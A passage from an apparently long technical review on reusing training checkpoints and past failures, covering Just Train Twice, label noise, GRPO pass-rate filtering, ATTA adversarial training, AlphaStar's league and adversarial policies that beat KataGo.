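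| Group | Training pictures | Over-representation in the error set | Ordinary model's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 72.6% |

The background alone gives the right answer for 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%. A network that learns to use the background before it learns much about birds will soon get most of those right and most of the other 240 wrong. With more training, it can memorise the 240 exceptions, which empties the error set, but it will still tend to fail on new pictures of waterbirds on land. So the method can work even if the finished model gets those particular training pictures right, as long as it is weak on the same kind of picture as the early model.

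The early checkpoint's error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. Stopping training between epochs 40 and 60 worked well on Waterbirds, while stopping much earlier or later gave a less useful error set. Liu and colleagues say they lack a good explanation of why early checkpoints so consistently rely on the misleading cue.

They tried the method on three other datasets. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and very few of the blond people in the training set are men. In MultiNLI, it predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither, and words such as "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of particular religions, races or genders are the misleading cue. Group DRO, the comparison in the last column, requires a group label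 for every training example and trains the model to reduce the loss on the group where it is highest.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but its accuracy over all the test examples was 1.5 to 7.6 points below the best method's, depending on the dataset, with a mean of 4.2. All these figures come from examples the final model had not trained on, so it had learned something about the groups that applied beyond the examples it saw more often.

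In another check that supports this, Liu and colleagues replaced each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed, falling from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit therefore came from the mix of groups rather than the particular pictures the early checkpoint got wrong.

They also tried updating the error set with the final model's current mistakes during training. Worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, but was 88.6% with updates every 50. Here an old checkpoint's errors worked better than frequently updated ones, perhaps because the current errors shift between groups as the model adjusts to the new weights.

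### Group labels and simple balancing

Just Train Twice needs group labels for a validation set, though not for the training set. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small (119 labelled pictures were enough for Waterbirds), but someone has to know about the misleading cue to label it.

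In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the method with much simpler ones on the same four datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. One of the simple methods, class reweighting, shows the model equal numbers of examples with each label and requires neither an early checkpoint nor group labels during training.

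| Average worst-group accuracy over four datasets | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

In this comparison, Just Train Twice was hardly better than ordinary training and took about twice as long. The main reason is that ordinary training did much better than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 47.2% in theirs. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely for good settings and picked the best epoch by worst-group accuracy, which may explain much of the difference. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice did beat ordinary training by 6.5 points, but class reweighting gained almost as much.

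The contents of the error sets help explain why balancing the classes works so well. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that just over half of the Waterbirds error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background is a good cue. About three quarters of the CelebA error set were blond women, who also fit the usual pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early checkpoints missed these examples because waterbirds and blond people are rare in the training data. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell by six points. So the early checkpoint is partly an indirect way to correct for rare labels, which a developer can do directly by counting the labels.

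Later work has not removed the need for group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison relied on group information to choose the final model, including those that trained without it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested Just Train Twice with different definitions of the groups and found that the method's success depended on the definition. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant for weaknesses that nobody has identified.

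Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that earlier papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues, often used validation sets with plenty of minority-group examples. Delzer and Bender tested other correction methods, including group DRO, with little data and validation sets as skewed as the training sets, conditions that might occur in medicine. With so few minority examples, they could not choose settings reliably. They did not test Just Train Twice, but it depends on the validation set in the same way.

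### Mislabelled examples

An early checkpoint will also get an example wrong if its label is wrong. Toneva and colleagues changed the labels of a random 20% of CIFAR10 and found that these photographs were among the most forgotten and that none was unforgettable. In their experiments with the original labels, leaving out often-forgotten photographs generally reduced accuracy more than leaving out rarely forgotten ones. The trend reversed for the most forgotten photographs, which suggests that some of them were harming accuracy.

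Swayamdipta and colleagues used low confidence to look for mislabelled examples. They flagged about 15,000 of the roughly 500,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample by hand, without seeing the original labels. In that sample, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others.

Because exceptions are rare in the training set, even a small share of wrong labels can fill much of the error set. Suppose that 5% of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, spread evenly, and that the early checkpoint classifies by background alone. Its prediction then differs from the label on 228 of the 240 exceptions, as intended, but also on 228 mislabelled pictures from the common groups. (The other 12 exceptions have wrong labels that match the background.) Half of the error set is therefore mislabelled, and the final model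 trains on those wrong labels λ times as often.

*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains that making the early model resistant to bad labels does not solve this. When an example is mislabeled, a resistant model's prediction still differs from the given label, so the example still ends up in the error set unless the labels are cleaned first.

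*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) measured how much bad labels harm related methods. With 30% of the labels in Waterbirds wrong, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. AFR, which gives more weight to examples that a first model did badly on, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Correcting labels by comparing each example with similar ones could also fail when the errors were concentrated in the minority groups. One such method fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%.

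### Where two checkpoints disagree

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, choose examples without looking at their labels. They run an early checkpoint and the finished model on data kept out of training, and pick the examples on which the two models' predicted probabilities differ most. Then they ask for labels for only those examples, which can number as few as 20, and fine-tune the finished model by training it a little further on them. This changes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label.

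The method doesn't use labels to choose examples, so a wrong label doesn't make an example more likely to be picked. It also doesn't assume that the early checkpoint relies on the misleading cue more than the finished model does. Just Train Twice makes that assumption, but LaBonte and colleagues found the reverse on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training went on.

They compared several ways of choosing fine-tuning examples. The table shows worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs. The method in the last row uses group labels to balance the fine-tuning data.

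| Examples used to fine-tune the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training with balanced classes) | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Those the early checkpoint got most wrong | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Those on which the two models disagreed most | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Random ones | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
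| Equal numbers from every group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Choosing by disagreement did nearly as well as using group labels on all four datasets. It also beat Idrissi and colleagues' results for Just Train Twice by 3 to 8 points on the three datasets where a comparison was possible. The comparison is not quite fair on Waterbirds, because its held-out pictures are much better balanced than its training pictures.

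But random examples did nearly as well, and slightly better on CivilComments. Most of the improvement on the first three datasets therefore came from fine-tuning the last layer on held-out data with balanced classes, which requires no old checkpoint. Disagreement helped most on MultiNLI, where it beat random choice by 5.7 points, but the results of both methods varied by several points between runs. The clearest finding about checkpoints is that choosing the early checkpoint's worst errors was about 15 points worse than choosing at random on CivilComments.

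LaBonte and colleagues still used a validation set with group labels to choose their settings, but they report that 1% of those labels was enough.

### Mathematics problems and pass rates

Developers of language models also choose training examples based on the model's past results on its training set. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct attempts is the problem's pass rate. Using pass rates from earlier in the run to measure difficulty takes little extra computation, because training already produces them.

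With a common training method called GRPO, the hardest problems are useless. For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards, s is their standard deviation, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

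If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so the model learns to prefer the correct ones. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the model's parameters.

A classifier can learn from a training example it gets wrong, because the example comes with the correct label. In GRPO, the model has to produce a correct answer itself before it can learn to prefer it.

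*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of a wasted group as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is now the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. For groups of eight, this works out as follows:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that a group of eight teaches the model anything |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
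| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Problems of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful. *DRIFT* (2026) treats success rates between 20% and 80% as the productive range. A developer could keep generating answers until at least one is right and one is wrong, but this takes about 10 attempts on average when the success rate is 10%, and about 100 when it is 1%, according to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

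Developers can filter out the useless problems at several points. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering before training, when the developers had the starting model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and dropped those it always or never solved. A starting model with seven billion parameters never solved 21.4% of the problems and always solved 32.4%, which left fewer than half.

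Such a measurement goes out of date as the model improves and starts to solve more of the problems on every attempt. A widely used alternative, DAPO, generates extra groups of answers throughout training and discards those in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. This keeps the selection current but wastes the computation spent on the discarded answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid that waste by predicting the model's success rate on each problem before the model attempts it. This predictor resembles Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor, but it is used to choose problems the model sometimes solves instead of those it is most likely to fail.

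These filters discard the problems that expose the model's worst weaknesses. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two training methods and found that the model's relative test score tended to be lower when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). But a model that is worse for any reason will fail every attempt on more problems, so this does not show that the lost training signal caused the lower scores.

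*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) makes some of these problems usable by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution and asking it to finish. The model succeeds more often when the beginning is longer, so changing the length adjusts the difficulty.

### Writing new problems from old failures

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used failed problems as a guide to writing new ones that were easier to use. They first trained a model with reinforcement learning and recorded its pass rate on each problem at every epoch. A problem counted as a weakness if its pass rate never reached 50% and trended downward, for example from 38% to 25%, 25% and then 13%. Under a strict reading, the rule excludes problems the model failed on every attempt, because a pass rate that stays at zero has no downward trend.

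The rest of the method goes like this:

1. A separate language model lists the mathematical concepts behind each failed problem, such as the properties of equilateral triangles.
2. It recombines concepts from the same branch of mathematics into new problems, writing more for the branches with higher failure rates.
3. Other models check the quality of the new problems and supply reference answers. A problem stays only if at least half of the answers agree.
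4. The partly trained model attempts each new problem several times, and the developers keep those with a pass rate of about 25% to 75%.
5. Training continues on the original problems and about 40,000 new ones.

The new problems thus cover the topics the checkpoint failed on, at a difficulty it can learn from. Liang and colleagues compared training that included these problems with training the same partly trained model for an equal number of further steps on the original problems alone. Average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks was 42.9% with the new problems and 40.4% without them for a model with three billion parameters, 56.7% and 46.7% for one with seven billion, and 68.4% and 60.7% for one with 32 billion.

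Part of the gain for the larger models comes from single runs on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, two competition exams with only 30 problems each. Liang and colleagues also report averages over 32 runs for these exams. With those averages, the gain falls from 10.0 to 8.3 points for the seven-billion-parameter model and from 7.7 to 4.3 points for the largest.

Another experiment separates the benefit of targeting weaknesses from the benefit of having more problems, which these comparisons do not. The researchers took 40,000 extra problems from an existing collection, chosen either at random or because they resembled problems the model had failed. The model trained on the targeted problems did better. The other model quickly mastered the random problems, which then stopped providing any training signal.

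The helper models also seem to matter. When a 14-billion-parameter model did every step itself, its average rose by only 1.2 points, and its 32-run averages on both AIME exams fell. Liang and colleagues suggest that the original training data already suited AIME, and that a model of this size may not write hard enough problems.

They also went back to the problems that the seven-billion-parameter model had kept failing. Training with the new problems let it solve more of them than further training on the original set did, by up to 20% in intermediate algebra but only about 5% in geometry. The old problems were still in the training set, so this test largely repeats the training. The benchmarks are better evidence because they contain different problems, and the gains there show that the model got better at mathematics in general. But the main experiments measure only accuracy on fixed sets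 of problems, without a new search for problems that the retrained model fails. It is therefore unclear whether the model has fewer weak spots or is just more accurate on the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain.

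## From 2019: Carrying adversarial images from one epoch to the next

Developers can make hard examples as well as find them in a training set. In adversarial training on images, the training program alters each picture to fool the model, normally starting again from the original picture in every epoch. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that much of this repetition is unnecessary, because an alteration that fooled the previous epoch's checkpoint usually still fools the current one.

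### Making an adversarial image

Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, repeats this step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function, sgn, keeps only that direction, so every value goes up or down by α. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge. On CIFAR10, researchers usually allow a change of up to 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

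Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and α is 2. Four steps upwards take it to 108, and a fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient may point towards a lower value. If it does, the next step takes the pixel to 106. Many small steps usually find a more damaging image than one large step because the program recalculates the gradient after each small step.

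This recalculation also makes the method slow, since every step requires running the network forwards and backwards. When Zheng and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier with ten-step attacks, training took 2,027 minutes, including 1,813 for the attacks. Ordinary training took 55 minutes. Using one step instead of ten cut the time to 435 minutes, but the model's accuracy under attack (the share of test images it labels correctly after an attacker alters them) fell from 47.1% to 22.3%.

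### Transfer between neighbouring checkpoints

An attack transfers if an image made to fool one model also fools another. To measure transfer, Zheng and colleagues trained a model adversarially and kept its checkpoints from the three epochs before the current one. They also trained three more models the same way from different random seeds. They attacked the three checkpoints and the three other models, and tried the resulting images on the current model.

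They compared how many images fooled each model and how high a loss the images caused. By both measures, attacks on the three preceding checkpoints kept over 93% of their strength, while attacks on the separately trained models kept less. Failures therefore persist almost completely over three epochs, but the test doesn't show how quickly they fade after that.

Zheng and colleagues next tried spreading one attack over many epochs, with a single step against each checkpoint in turn. On CIFAR10, ten such steps raised the loss as much as 12 steps against the current model. On handwritten digits, 40 such steps raised it as much as about 35 against the current model. A step against a recent checkpoint was therefore roughly as effective as a step against the current model.

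### The ATTA algorithm

Their training method, ATTA, uses this to replace most of the attack steps:

1. Start each picture with a small random alteration.
2. In every epoch, take one or a few gradient steps from the picture's stored alteration, and train the model on the result.
3. Store the new alteration for the next epoch.
4. Every few epochs, throw away the stored alterations and start again from step 1.

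Data augmentation complicates the third step. To get more variety from a training set, developers usually flip or shift each picture at random in every epoch. An alteration made for a flipped picture of a cat no longer lines up with the cat when a later epoch uses the picture unflipped. ATTA therefore reverses the flip or shift before storing the alteration, then applies the next epoch's flip or shift to the picture and the alteration together. With one attack step per epoch, this raised accuracy under attack from 42.6% to 51.0%. Dropping data augmentation gave only 41.6%.

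The resets in the fourth step limit how long failures persist. Zheng and colleagues explain that the parameters change drastically early in training, so alterations from those epochs "tend to be useless for subsequent epochs". An attack still works after small changes to the model, but once the parameters have changed enough, it is no longer a good starting point.

However, they don't report how ATTA performs without resets, so the size of this effect is unknown. They reset every ten epochs on CIFAR10 and never on handwritten digits. They may have skipped resets on the digits because the attack needed more time there. The permitted change was 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 and each step was 0.01, so an attack with one step per epoch needs about 30 epochs to reach the limit.

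These alterations work only briefly, which is compatible with the stable difficulty rankings that Toneva and colleagues found. A photograph can stay hard throughout training while the specific pixel changes that cause the model to make errors keep shifting.

### Lower cost and higher robustness

Zheng and colleagues report that one version of ATTA reached comparable robustness with 12 to 14 times less training time, and that another raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 by up to 7.2 percentage points. The table gives their CIFAR10 figures for standard adversarial training and for TRADES, a variant that also trains the model to give similar predictions for the original and altered images.

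| Training method | Attack steps per epoch | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 47.1% | 2,027 minutes |
| Standard with ATTA | 1 | 51.0% | 134 minutes |
| Standard with ATTA | 10 | 54.3% | 690 minutes |
| TRADES | 10 | 56.6% | 2,028 minutes |
| TRADES with ATTA | 3 | 56.4% | 320 minutes |
| TRADES with ATTA | 10 | 57.3% | 752 minutes |

Carrying alterations over accounts for only part of the time saved. With ten steps, ATTA attacks the images as much per epoch as the standard method does, yet it finished in about a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues trained with ATTA for 40 epochs and ran the standard method with its developers' recommended settings, so the difference probably reflects a shorter training run. They argue that stronger attacks make the model converge faster, which would justify stopping sooner. Cutting the steps from ten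 to one made ATTA another five times faster.

The gain in robustness is less certain. It was only 0.7 points under TRADES. It was 7.3 points under standard training, but the baseline there may have been poorly trained. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a similar network by the standard method and measured 53.5% accuracy under a 50-step attack, compared with 48.9% for ATTA with one step per epoch.

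These are all fresh attacks on test images, but they use the same method as in training. When Zheng and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 100, one-step ATTA's lead over standard training shrank from 3.9 points to 1.4.

### Results under AutoAttack

A model can resist projected gradient descent without being robust, for instance if its gradients point the attacker in unhelpful directions. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposed a tougher standard test called AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

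Against one defence that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks left accuracies of 49.1%, 52.6%, 78.9% and 89.3% when run separately, and 48.0% when combined. The gap between AutoAttack and ordinary gradient attacks can be much larger. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. In December 2025, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* still described AutoAttack as the most reliable evaluation to date.

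Zheng and colleagues' paper came out before AutoAttack, but Huang and colleagues later used AutoAttack to test one-step ATTA. The table shows their results for CIFAR10, with training times in brackets.

| Training method | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ten steps | 46.0% (1.23 hours) | 51.3% (8.49 hours) |
| One step from a random start | 43.0% (0.22 hours) | 0.0% (1.67 hours) |
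| One step from last epoch's alteration (ATTA) | 42.5% (0.30 hours) | 46.8% (1.70 hours) |
| ATTA with a step size adjusted to each image (ATAS) | 45.4% (0.30 hours) | 48.7% (1.63 hours) |

ATTA was four to five times faster than the standard method, which fits the part of the original speedup that came from using fewer steps, but it was 3.5 to 4.4 points less robust. So the stronger test supported the claim that ATTA is faster but not the claim that it is more robust, at least for the one-step version. Huang and colleagues didn't test ATTA with ten steps.

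The 0.0% in the table comes from a model that improved only on the inputs it was shown, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the model suddenly becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack it trains on, while its accuracy under a multi-step attack drops to almost zero. Huang and colleagues explain that one large step tends to land near the edge of the permitted range. Training can then lower the loss near the edge while raising it further inside, where a multi-step attack will find it.

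ATTA avoided the collapse here, but Huang and colleagues found that it does collapse if its steps are too large. Such a collapse may also break the link between epochs that ATTA relies on. In pictures in *Make Some Noise* (2022), the alterations from one-step training look consistent from epoch to epoch at first, then become hard to interpret after the collapse.

### Later methods

Huang and colleagues' own method, ATAS, still starts from the previous epoch's alteration. It takes smaller steps on pictures where the loss is steep, because those are the most likely to cause a collapse. The steepness for each picture stays fairly stable during training, so it too seems to be mostly a property of the picture.

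*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) uses more of the training run. One version of its method, FGSM-PGI, keeps a running total of each image's gradient signs over all previous epochs and multiplies the old total by a constant μ before adding the latest signs. With μ below 1, a gradient from k epochs ago counts only μᵏ as much as a new one, so old checkpoints lose influence gradually and no reset is needed.

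*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six starting points for one-step training on CIFAR10 and found that reusing old attacks was only slightly better than starting at random. Three kinds of random start led to accuracies of 41.3% to 42.4% under AutoAttack. Starting from the previous epoch's alteration, as ATTA does, gave 42.8%, and FGSM-PGI's start gave 43.3%. A start generated by a second network gave 47.9%, but training took 83 minutes instead of 51.

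FGSM-PGI does much better as a complete method, which adds a loss term to keep the model's predictions stable. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods, not including ATTA, using the same networks and training settings. On CIFAR10, FGSM-PGI reached 49.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,647 seconds. The best version of the standard ten-step method, which averages the model's parameters during training, reached 50.5% in 7,027 seconds.

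*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out that the stored alterations require no extra gradient calculations. They take up memory, however. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of larger pictures, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for the standard method. LIET, a one-step method from Pan, Yao and two colleagues, was about as robust as FGSM-PGI on both datasets and used only 4.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet. Carrying attacks between epochs is therefore one of several ways to make one-step training work.

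### Forgetting earlier attacks

ATTA stores only the latest alteration of each picture, so the model never sees the older ones again and might lose its resistance to them. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, tested this by dividing training into five equal stages and collecting adversarial images that the model classified correctly in each stage. The table shows the share of these images that the finished model still classified correctly.

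| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 88.4% | 91.4% | 89.2% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 77.7% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR10, the finished model failed on about a tenth of the images that an earlier checkpoint had handled. Replaying only the earlier checkpoint's failures would miss all of these.

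It is less clear that later training steadily erases what the model learned earlier. Wang and Ding selected images that the model had just got right, some probably by a small margin, so it would get a few wrong again even without systematic forgetting. If forgetting built up over time, the model should do worst on the oldest images. But on CIFAR10, it did hardly better on images from the last stage than on images from the first. It did noticeably worse on first-stage images only on the two harder datasets.

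In a second experiment, Wang and Ding saved the adversarial images from the end of each stage and trained a model on each set in turn, without returning to earlier sets. On CIFAR10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.3% to 42.2%. This effect is much stronger, but the model trained on each fixed set until it stopped improving, whereas normal adversarial training makes new attacks in every epoch.

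Their remedy uses old checkpoints as teachers. The program saves a checkpoint every 20 epochs and shows each new adversarial image to all the saved ones. It then adds a term to the usual adversarial loss that pulls the current model's predictions towards theirs:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, D(\pi_j \,\|\, \pi)$$

Here πⱼ is the set of probabilities that checkpoint j gives to the possible labels, and π is the current model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ more. The weight wⱼ is the probability that checkpoint j gives to the correct label, so a checkpoint that gets the image wrong has less influence. If one checkpoint gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, the first gets three quarters of their combined weight. Wang and Ding set λ to 0.5.

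They compared this on CIFAR10 with several methods for preventing forgetting in models that learn a series of tasks. Four of these methods replay stored images, here up to 500,000 adversarial images from earlier in training.

| Addition to standard adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 85.3% |
| Replaying old adversarial images (four methods) | 47.1% to 48.1% | 82.2% to 83.0% |
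| Matching an earlier checkpoint on new attacks | 50.5% | 83.8% |
| Matching all saved checkpoints on new attacks | 51.6% | 84.5% |

Replaying old attacks barely improved robustness and lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The old checkpoints were much more useful for their predictions on new attacks than for supplying old ones. AutoAttack creates new attacks on test images, so the gain of 3.9 points is real robustness, though only to changes within the bound used in training.

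The improvement was smaller on larger networks, 0.3 to 2.0 points depending on the dataset and training method. Averaging the parameters over the course of training is simpler and gives part of the improvement. With TRADES on CIFAR10, averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 53.8%, and using the checkpoints as teachers raised it to 54.3%.

The method reduced forgetting. The finished CIFAR10 model got 95.7% of the collected images right, up from 90.0%. But this doesn't prove that less forgetting made the model more robust. Matching several teachers also stops a model from fitting its training attacks too closely, and Wang and Ding found that robustness declined much less late in training with their method. They suggest that forgetting may be partly responsible for that decline and leave the question to later work.

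## From 2022: Go programs attacked through their checkpoints and then retrained

Replaying stored attacks barely helped Wang and Ding's image classifiers. In games, an old checkpoint is more useful because it can play against the current program and respond to its moves. Developers have long trained programs against their own past versions. In 2022, researchers used a Go program's checkpoints to train an attacker against it. The program's developers retrained it on the attacks, and researchers then attacked it again, which directly tested whether the retraining had made it more robust.

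### Playing against past versions

A program can learn a two-player game by self-play, which means playing against its own latest version. It may then cycle through strategies without making progress, even though each version beats the one before it. In DeepMind's (2019) example of rock-paper-scissors, a program that prefers rock switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The program can also forget how to beat older versions because it no longer plays them.

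Fictitious play avoids this by training each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. Against equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, no choice does better than another, so the program gains nothing by switching. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted this idea for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for a strategy video game. They saved copies of their agents throughout training, and these formed a "league" of almost 900 players. Choosing opponents from the league at random would waste many games on old versions that the agent almost always beats. An agent therefore met a past player B with probability

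$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_{C}(1-w_C)^p}$$

Here w is the agent's win rate against each player, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three old versions 100%, 80% and 40% of the time. The terms are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent never plays the first version and plays the second in 10% of games and the third in 90%.

The main agents played half of their games by this rule and 35% against the latest agents. The other 15% were against past versions they could no longer beat and past "exploiters", agents trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games could practise against the main agents' earlier versions, mostly those it beat about half the time. Once an exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, a copy of it joined the league, and the exploiter returned to its starting parameters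 to look for another weakness.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the training. Plain self-play produced a highly rated agent, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged only 46%. For the three methods that used past versions as opponents, the figure was 69% to 71%. Adding exploiters, including some that targeted the whole league, raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap that corresponds to winning about 84% of games.

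The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. During training, the main agents did steadily better against test opponents that followed particular human strategies, and the exploiters did worse. Each exploiter was in effect a small new attack, so this is some evidence that the agents became harder to exploit. But Vinyals and colleagues note that the games against humans don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly to find a weakness. Training against past versions protects an agent only against strategies that some version has used.

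### Attacking KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

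In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run this network but not read its parameters.

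The adversary therefore started with random parameters, which also encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong KataGo, so it learns as little from the results as a model does from a mathematics problem it always fails. KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board, so the adversary could learn something from lost games, though not how to win.

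Wang and colleagues solved this with KataGo's checkpoints, which its developers publish. The adversary first played against an early checkpoint and moved to the next when it won more than half of its games. At the last checkpoint, the researchers increased KataGo's search in steps. The early checkpoints were weaker partly because they were smaller networks. KataGo's developers had switched to larger ones during training.

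The first adversary began its training against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary learned to get KataGo to pass while behind on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training had. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

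The rule also created a new weakness, because it forced the patched KataGo to play a losing move in positions where the best move was to pass. Another adversary learned to exploit this but lost to the unpatched version.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, starting from a much earlier checkpoint. It went through 11 checkpoints and then faced the last one with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move. It learned to make KataGo build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack also worked on the unpatched KataGo:

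| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

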